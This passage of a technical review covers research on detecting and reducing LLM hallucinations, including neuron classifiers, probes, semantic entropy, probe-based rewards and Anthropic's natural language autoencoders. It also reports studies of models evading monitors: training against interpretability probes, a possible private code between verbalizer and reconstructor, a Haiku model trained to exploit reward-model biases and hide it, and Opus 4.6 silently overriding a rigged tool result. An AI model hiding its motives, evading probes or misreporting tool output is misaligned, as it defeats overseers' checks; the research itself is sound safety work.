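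The study's figures overstate how well some of these classifiers detect hallucinations, because the study pooled four datasets with very different error rates. The medical model Meditron got 74% of one set of exam questions wrong but only 5% of a set of automatically generated questions. A detector that only recognised which dataset a question came from, and ranked answers by that dataset's error rate, would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The Meditron classifier scored 0.796 on the pooled data, but only 0.58 to 0.61 on single sets of exam questions. For Llama, recognising the dataset would give only about 0.67, and classifiers trained and tested on a single dataset scored 0.79 to 0.97. The Llama result is therefore much better evidence that the signal is spread over many neurons.

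### Turning the neurons up and down

To find out what H-neurons influence, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0, which switches them off, and 3. They did not report how this changes the rate of invented facts. They suspected that hallucination is one case of "over-compliance", in which a model satisfies a request at the expense of truth or safety, and measured four other cases of it:

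  - accepting a false premise, such as a question about the feathers of cats

  - adopting false information from a supplied text

  - giving up a correct answer after the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

  - following harmful instructions

Compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, so raising it from 0 to 3 added roughly 7 to 9 points. The increase was not always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the tendency to give up correct answers first rose and then fell.

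These changes would mean little if random neurons produced them too. In *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, the blogger Hugo Nguyen repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B and confirmed the effect, though he also found flaws in the standard evaluations. According to his notes, *Progress*, compliance was 64.2% with the H-neurons switched off and 70.5% with their activations tripled. It stayed near 66% when he made the same changes to random neurons. Nobody has reviewed this work, but it suggests that the effect on compliance is specific to H-neurons. The effect is also small, since the model still complied in most cases with the H-neurons switched off.

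### Do wrong answers become rarer?

If H-neurons cause hallucinations, switching them off should reduce the number of wrong answers. Three studies found no such improvement. Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the neurons for each task in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.2 percentage points, well within the range expected by chance. Tripling the activations had no clear effect either. Vankadaru and colleagues found that changing selected neurons affected the output about as little as changing random ones, with no significant advantage in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of these tests included fewer than 50 wrong answers, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

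Cavus and colleagues found a significant effect, but in the wrong direction. When they switched off nine H-neurons in Gemma, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, or about 12 questions in 500. They count this as evidence that H-neurons control the behaviour. However, switching off random neurons in the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%, and the significance test compared the model without H-neurons to the intact model, not to the model without the random neurons. Doubling the H-neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly. Slight general damage to the model could explain all these results, but the researchers did not test its other abilities.

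Another possible explanation is that H-neurons push a model to answer when it should decline. Switching them off would then turn some wrong answers into "I don't know". Cavus and colleagues scored refusals as wrong, so their results would not show this improvement, and the score would fall if the model also declined questions it would have answered correctly. Vaddi and Vaddi also labelled answers by whether they matched the correct one, and most of their tasks offer a fixed set of answers, which gives a model little reason to decline.

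### Neurons for invented citations

The best evidence that particular neurons affect factual errors comes from the references that models write to academic papers. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that predict errors in each part of a reference. They added a small L2 penalty to make the classifier more likely to keep similar neurons together. They also repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons that appeared more than 60% of the time. This left 224 neurons for titles and 78 for authors, out of nearly 1.8 million.

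Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. But each condition had only about 100 references, so each gain amounts to six or seven references. The same treatment did not help with years, made venues (the journal or conference) less accurate, and barely changed DOIs, the identifiers that publishers assign to papers.

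Quadrupling the title neurons' activations had a much larger effect. Only 4.7% of titles, 2.4% of DOIs and none of the author lists were then correct, which looks more like a general failure of recall than a change to titles alone. The researchers did not quadruple random neurons for comparison, but when they switched off random ones, correct titles fell to 59.9%, a surprisingly large drop for so few neurons. A larger sample would show whether the gains are real, but these experiments do not rule out that some neurons contribute to specific kinds of invented detail.

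### Were the neurons there before fine-tuning?

Gao and colleagues applied each classifier, without retraining it, to the corresponding base model. They kept the base model's answers short by ending each question with "Answer:" and stopping generation at the end of the line. The classifiers ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than chance for all six models and all three datasets. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was above 0.86 for both Mistral models.

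They also measured how much fine-tuning had changed each neuron. For its input and output vectors, they computed

change = 1 − cosine similarity between the vector before and after fine-tuning

A vector that keeps its direction has a change of 0, and one that turns by 90 degrees has a change of 1. In most of the models, H-neurons had changed less than the average neuron. But the comparison left out the gate vector, so fine-tuning could still have altered when these neurons activate.

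These results are good evidence that the predictive signal exists before fine-tuning. This agrees with the statistical argument by Kalai and colleagues that pretraining creates pressure to invent facts, although that argument doesn't require any special neurons. The results are weaker evidence that H-neurons make the base model hallucinate, because the researchers changed the neurons' activations only in the chat models. If the signal is spread over many neurons, almost any good selection of neurons from the chat model might also predict hallucinations in the base model.

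### A tendency to comply?

If H-neurons track compliance, that would explain why they affect how models respond to false premises and harmful requests, as well as predicting factual errors. It also fits the finding that amplifying them leads to fewer refusals. If the neurons only registered that a name was unfamiliar, the familiar-name circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that amplifying them should lead to more refusals.

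But the researchers didn't select the neurons for compliance. They trained the classifier on right and wrong answers, and the model had complied by answering in both cases, so the classifier never had to distinguish answering from declining. At most, it could have found neurons that are more active when the model answers without knowing the answer.

One of the four tests also measures behaviour that users often want. The test supplies a text containing false information, and a model "over-complies" if it follows the text instead of its own knowledge. But a model summarising a rental contract should follow the text. Under this test's criterion, replacing the contract's notice period with a more common one would count as resisting.

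Amplifying H-neurons might instead weaken the model's recall of facts. A model with weaker recall would more easily accept a false premise, follow a misleading text or abandon a correct answer when challenged. But weaker recall is a poorer explanation of why the model follows harmful instructions, so the compliance account is still somewhat more plausible. Neither account explains hallucination by the standards for a single neuron, since a classifier's weight doesn't show what text activates a neuron or what the neuron writes.

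Researchers could test the two accounts by taking new questions that a model always answers wrongly, switching off its H-neurons, and counting the right answers, wrong answers and refusals. As a control, they would repeat the test with random neurons switched off instead. If the H-neurons promote compliance, refusals should replace some of the wrong answers. If they interfere with recall, some of the wrong answers should become right.

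## Can hallucinations be detected or reduced without being explained?

H-neurons predicted wrong answers better than they controlled them, but prediction is enough for many purposes. For example, an engineer who wants to warn users about a doubtful date only needs a signal that tends to accompany invented dates, even if nobody knows what causes the model to invent them.

### Why there is a signal to read

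When Llama 3 8B recalls a fact about a person, attention carries information from the name to the last token, making the last-token vectors for different people less similar. Cheang and colleagues found that by layer 25, the average cosine similarity between these vectors was about 0.2 when the model answered correctly. When it invented an answer using little information from the name, the similarity was still about 0.5, because the vectors mostly reflected their shared sentence pattern. A linear probe can pick out the cluster formed by these more similar vectors without any information about why the model chose a particular answer.

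The signal therefore measures recall rather than truth, so probes do badly on associated hallucinations. A much cruder measure, Wikipedia page views, can also pick up part of the signal. Cheang and colleagues ranked people by page views, and this ranking alone detected the other errors with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for probes on the activations.

The strength of the signal also varies within an answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that it is strong right after the prompt, weakens as the model writes, and peaks at the tokens that state the answer. In the botanist example, the signal would be strongest at the date. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a study of 12 models, blocked the flow of information from the question and found that for some answers the signal comes from the generated answer rather than the question. A single probe score may therefore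 combine evidence from different sources.

### Asking the same question several times

Semantic entropy detects uncertainty without using activations. The model answers a question several times, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then, as *HalluScan* (2026) defines it,

semantic entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

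DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so each has a share of one third and the entropy is log 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers. The entropy would have been 0.64 if two of the dates had agreed and 0 if all three had, even if one was written as "14 March" and another as "March 14th".

A model that gives the same wrong date every time also has an entropy of 0, so the method misses consistent errors. It also takes five to ten times the usual computation, according to Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. They trained a probe to estimate the entropy from the activations of a single answer, which removes almost all of the extra computation. The probe needs no fact-checked labels because it is trained to predict entropy rather than truth, but for the same reason it should miss consistent errors too.

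### Building a probe for long answers

A biography or legal summary may contain dozens of true and invented claims, so a single score for the whole text is of little use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

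To get training data, the researchers asked models for detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and published references. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations. For their two main models, they used about 25,000 labelled texts, including some short trivia answers.

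The probe is a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream h, taken about 95% of the way through the model's layers:

score = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A label covers a whole phrase, but the error may be in only one of its tokens. In an invented "born in 2002", perhaps only "02" is wrong. If the probe gives the four tokens scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, a loss that treats every token separately would penalise the three low scores, although nothing is wrong with "born" or "in". Obeso and colleagues start with such a loss because it gives the probe many examples to learn from, then gradually replace it with one that uses only the highest score in the phrase. This second loss is low for an invented phrase if any token scores high, and for a true phrase only if every token scores low.

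Finally, the engineer chooses a threshold, and the system flags any entity whose highest score is above it. A lower threshold catches more invented entities but also flags more true ones.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two main models. Each cell shows the AUROC, followed by the share of errors caught when the threshold wrongly flags 10% of correct items:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
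|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The LoRA probe also fine-tunes the layers below it. This changes the model that the probe is supposed to monitor, so Obeso and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's output. With a suitable penalty, the smaller main model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote almost as it did before, and the AUROC on long answers was still 0.89.

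The comparison on long answers is somewhat biased towards the probes because Claude labelled both the training and the test data. A probe could learn Claude's habits as a fact-checker, while semantic entropy uses no labels. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 entities. The probes' advantage was less consistent on TriviaQA and MATH, which have known answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the next-token probabilities beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, 0.94 to 0.92.

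*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) also found that simple measures do well on trivia. In five of seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, the probability the model assigned to its own answer detected hallucinations better than a linear probe did. Probes therefore have the clearest advantage in long answers, where a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased a true statement differently.

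Roy and colleagues also tried adding the probe's direction to the residual stream and subtracting it, but neither corrected any wrong answers. They changed only one layer at one position, and they would have counted "I don't know" as a failure. It is also unclear how a direction shared by thousands of wrong answers could supply a specific missing fact, such as one person's birthday.

A probe can at least stop the model from answering. In another experiment, Obeso and colleagues replaced an answer with an abstention as soon as any token's score passed the threshold. Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of the short questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised this accuracy, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this tradeoff impractical for real products.

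### New subjects and other models

Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, with an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on short answers. Probes trained on short answers transferred less well to long ones, with a gap of about 0.10, which is unfortunate because short answers are much cheaper to label.

Probes transferred surprisingly well between models. When Obeso and colleagues had one model read text written by another, the reading model's probe usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of its result on that model's own text. The probe has no access to the activations of the model that wrote the text, so it cannot be detecting a failure of recall in that model. It may be responding to whether the reading model recognises the entity. This would explain why larger models made better detectors and why all the probes did worse on text from larger models, which may state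 true facts that a smaller reading model has never learned.

The largest model in that study has 70 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about the largest commercial models. The method also targets invented entities, and Obeso and colleagues expect it to be less reliable for false connections between real ones, such as crediting Karpathy with the paper he did not write.

For answers that depend on a supplied text, *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another without further training. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. The training data contained no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores, but it did contain summaries. A probe trained on other documents is therefore not a reliable way to catch the changed notice period in a summary of a rental contract.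 H-neuron classifiers had a similar problem with unfamiliar tasks.

A detector may also continue to rank outputs well on new data but need a different threshold. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), the variant with the best AUROC did much worse on Google's Gemma 4 26B with a fixed threshold, because the threshold did not suit all the datasets. AUROC does not measure this problem, since it depends only on how scores compare with each other.

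Some detectors read only the text, without using the model's activations. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained such detectors to find errors in reasoning. Their smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat much larger general reasoning models, and performance improved with size up to 8 billion parameters.

A hallucination detector may score highly on reasoning problems without examining the reasoning. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) replaced the final answer in each solution with the correct one and left the steps unchanged. For example, if a solution miscalculated 17 times 24 as 418, this would change the last line to 408 but keep the mistaken step. A detector that evaluates the steps should still flag the solution. The verdicts of many existing text-based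 detectors changed considerably, which suggests that these detectors had relied largely on the final answers.

### How often is an alarm right?

When only 5% of claims are invented, most alarms can be false, as in the earlier example of a detector that wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers. Even if it wrongly flagged only 10% of correct claims and still caught 80% of invented ones, it would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones per 1,000 claims, so about 30% of its alarms would be right. In an answer with 60 claims, it would raise about eight alarms, of which two or three would be justified.

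In general, if b is the share of claims that are invented, r the share of these that the detector catches and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags,

share of alarms that are right = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The same detector can therefore be reliable in one setting and a nuisance in another. In the study that included Gemma 4 26B, the model hallucinated on 85% of questions when it had no evidence to work from, and on 13% when it had evidence. The table applies the formula with r = 80% and f = 10%:

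| Share of claims invented | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 13% (Gemma with evidence) | 55% |
| 85% (Gemma without evidence) | 98% |

Consider a detector that catches 80% of invented claims when 5% of all claims are invented. For four out of five of its alarms to be right, it can wrongly flag only about 1% of the true claims. The LoRA probe for Llama 3.3 70B is far from this target, since it caught 72% of invented entities in long factual answers but wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. As models become more accurate, detectors have to improve to keep the same share of correct alarms.

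The labels have this problem too. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unchanged entities as hallucinations. If only 5% of entities were invented, then at these rates Claude would mark about 40 of every 1,000 entities correctly and about 150 wrongly. Researchers would need a better fact-checker to measure how well a probe works on a model that rarely makes things up.

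### A direction for making things up

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to measure a model's general tendency to make things up, whereas a token-level probe is used to check single claims. An engineer supplies the name and description of a trait, such as flattery or hallucination, and an automated pipeline writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations during the two sets of responses.

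Anthropic tested this on two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the hallucination vector to the activations made the models invent information, so the vector can cause hallucinations. An engineer can monitor a model by measuring how far its current activations point along the vector. When a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) encouraged the model to invent information, the vector was active before the response began and predicted how the model would respond.

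That test resembles the procedure that produced the vector, since both use prompts that encourage or discourage invention. A model that makes things up because the prompt invites it may be in a different internal state from one that gives a wrong birthday in answer to a sincere question, so the test is weaker evidence that the vector would predict ordinary factual errors.

Persona vectors seem more useful for examining training. Anthropic fine-tuned models on flawed data, including mathematics problems with wrong solutions, and found that the models also became more inclined to hallucinate in general. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training reversed the change but made the models less capable. Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards worked better, limiting the trait with little or no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Because the added vector already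 supplied the shift towards hallucination, training moved the weights less in that direction.

An engineer can also screen data before training by measuring how strongly each example activates the vector. Anthropic did this with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and fine-tuned models on high-scoring, random and low-scoring samples. The high-scoring samples increased the trait more than random ones, and the low-scoring samples usually increased it less. Some flagged examples looked harmless to people and to a language model judge. For instance, responses to vague requests promoted hallucination, perhaps because the model had filled in details that the user never gave. Screening can therefore identify one cause of hallucination in the training data, but it doesn't explain how the trained model later invents a particular fact.

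### Probes as rewards

Reinforcement learning has a model try many outputs and adjusts its weights to make highly rewarded ones more likely. To use it against hallucinations, a developer needs a reward that reflects whether claims are true, but checking every claim on the web is slow and expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) replaced most of this checking with probes. They used Google's Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 prompts similar to those Obeso and colleagues had written.

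Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled a set of Gemma's answers, and the researchers trained four probes to imitate its judgements. In use, the system works as follows:

  1. One probe finds phrases that make a checkable claim, and a second estimates whether each claim is invented.

  2. If the second probe raises an alarm, Gemma looks at the claim again in a separate context and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it.

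  3. The third probe grades retractions and the fourth grades corrections. During training, these grades are part of the reward.

The full reward multiplies the probe's grade by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for legibility and one for staying on topic, so an unreadable response gets a low reward even if the probe grades it highly. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

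Hallucinations fell by 58% when the trained model ran together with the probes and chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The table divides every 100 original hallucinations according to what happened to them:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| The trained model no longer produced them | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the text prevented later errors | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions dealt with them directly, on balance | 13 |
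| Remained | 42 |

So a user who received only the trained model, without the probes, would see 10% fewer hallucinations. Much of the remaining reduction does not depend on reinforcement learning. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, reports that inserting corrections from Gemma before this training prevented about 25 later errors per 100. Apparently, a model is less likely to make further errors in an answer once the answer includes a correction.

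The trained model achieved this result while making almost as many checkable claims per answer as before training (63.4 compared with 63.6), although the number fell to 59.1 when the system inserted corrections. Most benchmark scores barely changed, but the MMLU score fell by 2 points.

In the final system, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were invented, but the probes caught only 56% of all invented claims. Gemma then handled 42% of the caught ones badly. The prompts produce many errors because they ask for many obscure details. On text with fewer errors, a smaller share of the flagged claims would be invented.

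In the obscure botanist example, such a system might retract "14 March 1871" before the user relies on it, but it would not show the engineer why Gemma produced that date. Prasad and colleagues say that the mechanisms behind their improvements remain unclear, and Goodfire can only suggest reasons why a model might not use a warning signal it already contains. The model may lack a clear indication that the user wants facts rather than fiction. Post-training may have rewarded confident invention. Or the model may check a fact in one place and write it in another, with too weak a connection between the two.

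### Does training on a detector spoil it?

Some AI safety researchers call training a model against the tools used to inspect it "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception. The model might stop deceiving people, or it might represent deception in a way that the probe misses. The reward would be the same in both cases, and the developer could no longer use the probe to check for deception. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* applies this objection to Goodfire's plans and argues that optimisation pressure eventually degrades any interpretability method. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* wants to keep such methods out of training as a "held-out test set".

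Goodfire's main safeguard is to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy processes the text written by the model in training, and the probes use the copy's activations. The model therefore cannot raise its reward by changing its internal representations unless its text also changes. Goodfire argues that truthful text is easier to learn than false text that the probes fail to detect.

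The results partly support this. After training, the reward probes chose corrections that Gemini graded as equally good, whether the probes read activations from the frozen copy or from the trained model. If training had taught the model to hide the relevant information, the probes should have done worse with the trained model's activations. But this comparison used a single training run, and Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might change the outcome.

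Freezing the copy does not help if the probe rewards the wrong thing. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study of a robot-control model, researchers used SAE features associated with success to choose between possible actions. The chosen actions had much higher feature scores, but the robot did not succeed more often. The model's weights never changed, so it could not have learned to hide anything. The features were a poor guide to success once researchers selected for them. A probe for good corrections could likewise give high scores for a confident tone or a familiar name.

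To rule this out, someone would have to check the corrected answers with a fact-checker that was not used in training. Goodfire used Gemini with the same prompts and search tools to label the training data and to measure the final result, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently would affect both. The researchers did audit the labels by hand. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* reports that Goodfire has since reproduced the method on its own training platform, Silico, but that is not an independent check.

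Such checks matter because other rewards for factual accuracy have failed them. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several earlier training methods and found that their rewards favoured length, format or brevity rather than the accuracy that benchmarks measure. The reward from one method, FLAME, scored the original model's answers higher than those of the model trained with it.

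*Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, describes the company's techniques as immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models today. One defense of this research, in the discussion around *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, is that giving up one method of monitoring may be worthwhile if others remain, and that the real danger is training on all of them. Developers can keep a method in reserve relatively easily for hallucinations, because people can still check facts such as birthdays against records. Nobody has an equivalent record of a model's hidden intentions, so success in reducing invented facts is weak evidence that the same training would be safe to use on those intentions.

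## What can the labs' newest tools tell an engineer about a failing model?

An engineer training a probe has to know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. When a model suddenly replies in the wrong language or ignores the result of a calculation, the engineer may have neither. In 2026 Anthropic introduced two methods for such cases, both of which translate activations into words. Goodfire launched a commercial platform for inspecting and changing models the same year. Anthropic has used its methods to investigate why Claude models broke into real computer systems.

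### From an activation to a paragraph and back

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a list of features, which someone then has to label. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) rewrites it as a short text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from three copies of the same language model:

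  1. The target model, which stays unchanged, processes a text. The researchers record its activation at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers.

  2. The verbalizer receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one token's usual vector. It writes four or five short passages.

  3. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces a vector. It consists of the target model's layers up to the one that supplied the activation, plus a final linear step.

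Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers reward descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. With h for the original activation and ĥ for the rebuilt one,

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation. If three descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to turn the same descriptions into more accurate vectors.

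Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − average squared error / average squared distance of activations from their mean

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained NLAs score 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions miss 20–40% of the variance.

This training fails if it starts from plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The descriptions keep the style of these lists through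 later training. They may also keep some of Claude's assumptions about how language models think, and the researchers acknowledge that this step introduces unknown biases.

### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one conversation, the user's mention of vodka does not seem to have caused the Russian reply. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

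They then counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five conversations where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Without this comparison, a verbalizer that often mentions foreign languages could have seemed right by chance.

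Because the signal was early and persistent, the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, the model would have learned to guess which language an English prompt had been translated from. They looked for such examples and found them.

This is good evidence because it comes from the training records and does not depend on the NLA being right. Retraining the model without these examples would be an even better test of whether they caused the problem. Anthropic could check the records because it has the training data, but an engineer using somebody else's model could not have tested the hypothesis this way.

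### A model that ignored its calculator

Another case is closer to hallucination. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

The NLA descriptions suggested the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, then used that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and this earlier answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model wrote its answer. The researchers therefore think the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive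 anyone.

The model got the arithmetic right but was unfaithful to its source, much as a summary would be if it replaced a contract's notice period with a more typical one. An engineer could test whether the two errors have the same cause by running both tools on contracts with unusual notice periods.

### Editing the description

The reconstructor also allows a causal test. When Opus 4.6 has to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it normally rhymes with "rabbit". The NLA description at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. With Δ for the difference between these vectors, they changed the activation h at the end of that line to

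new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The constant α sets how strong the change is relative to the size of the activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the vector for the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

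The added vector might just make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often than with a random vector. The edit did not name any number, so the description seems to have captured something that influenced the choice. However, the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

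### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help in a whole investigation by using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Anthropic then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

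An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model. The agent succeeded if its report went beyond listing the model's odd habits and showed that the model had learned they were documented biases of reward models. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the response, applied the NLA to that response and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

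According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with NLAs but no access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of runs. Without NLAs, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

This is a large relative improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. Their advantage may also come partly from the verbalizer having started as a copy of the misbehaving model, which had already learned about the invented study. The verbalizer could therefore mention reward-model bias even if the activation it was describing contained little sign of it. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but it weakens the evidence that the NLA read a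 motive from the activation. The researchers also extended an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which an agent with NLAs is more likely to find.

The benchmark also shows that an engineer doesn't always need an NLA. When agents could search the pretraining text, they often typed "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, and NLAs gave no further benefit. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. The choice of layer mattered too, as the output of an NLA for a later layer included individual biases but not the reward model behind them.

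### Why a false description can rebuild an activation

The NLA descriptions for the rhyming couplet referred to a line, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the prompt. The verbalizer is a language model and, like other language models, it invents details.

The reward does not prevent this, because it measures only how closely vectors match, not whether each statement is true of the text. Suppose an activation comes from a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, and the description "Korean royal history" gives a reconstruction error of 0.30. Adding "mentions King Jungjong" might bring the reconstruction closer to activations from other passages about Joseon politics and reduce the error to 0.28. Training would then favour the added detail even if this passage never mentions him.

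These numbers are made up, but experiments on Opus 4.6 show a similar pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy for an engineer to tell which claims in a particular description are false. The share of false claims also stayed roughly the same during training, although the reconstructions improved.

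The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which word order or punctuation carries information that a human reader would miss. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Longer training might change this, since some early runs that skipped the preparatory training on summaries produced garbled text while the FVE rose.

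A harder problem is that the verbalizer can add inferences that aren't in the activation. If an activation encodes only that the text is an exam question, the verbalizer might add that the model suspects it is being tested, because the two often go together. The reconstructor comes from the same model and may make the same association, so the reconstruction could still be good. Engineers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no comparable way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

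Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for general themes, because these are more often right than specific details. They also give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and try to confirm important claims by other means. For the botanist's birthday, an NLA might describe the activation before "14 March 1871" as a guess at a typical date. Before taking this as a sign of guessing, the engineer would have to check whether similar descriptions appear for Charles Darwin's birthday, which the model knows.

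The computation required limits how many such comparisons are practical. Training an NLA for Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the preparatory stage. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce 5 million tokens. The researchers consider roughly this length the practical limit for a single conversation. Using NLAs to monitor a model throughout its training would take far too much computation, whereas probes and sparse autoencoders might require little enough to be practical.

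### Words the model does not write

Anthropic's other new method is the J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons' output vectors. It turns an activation into a list of words instead of a paragraph. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, uses the J-lens to study what the paper calls the J-space, the set of vectors made by adding a few tokens' J-lens directions with positive weights.

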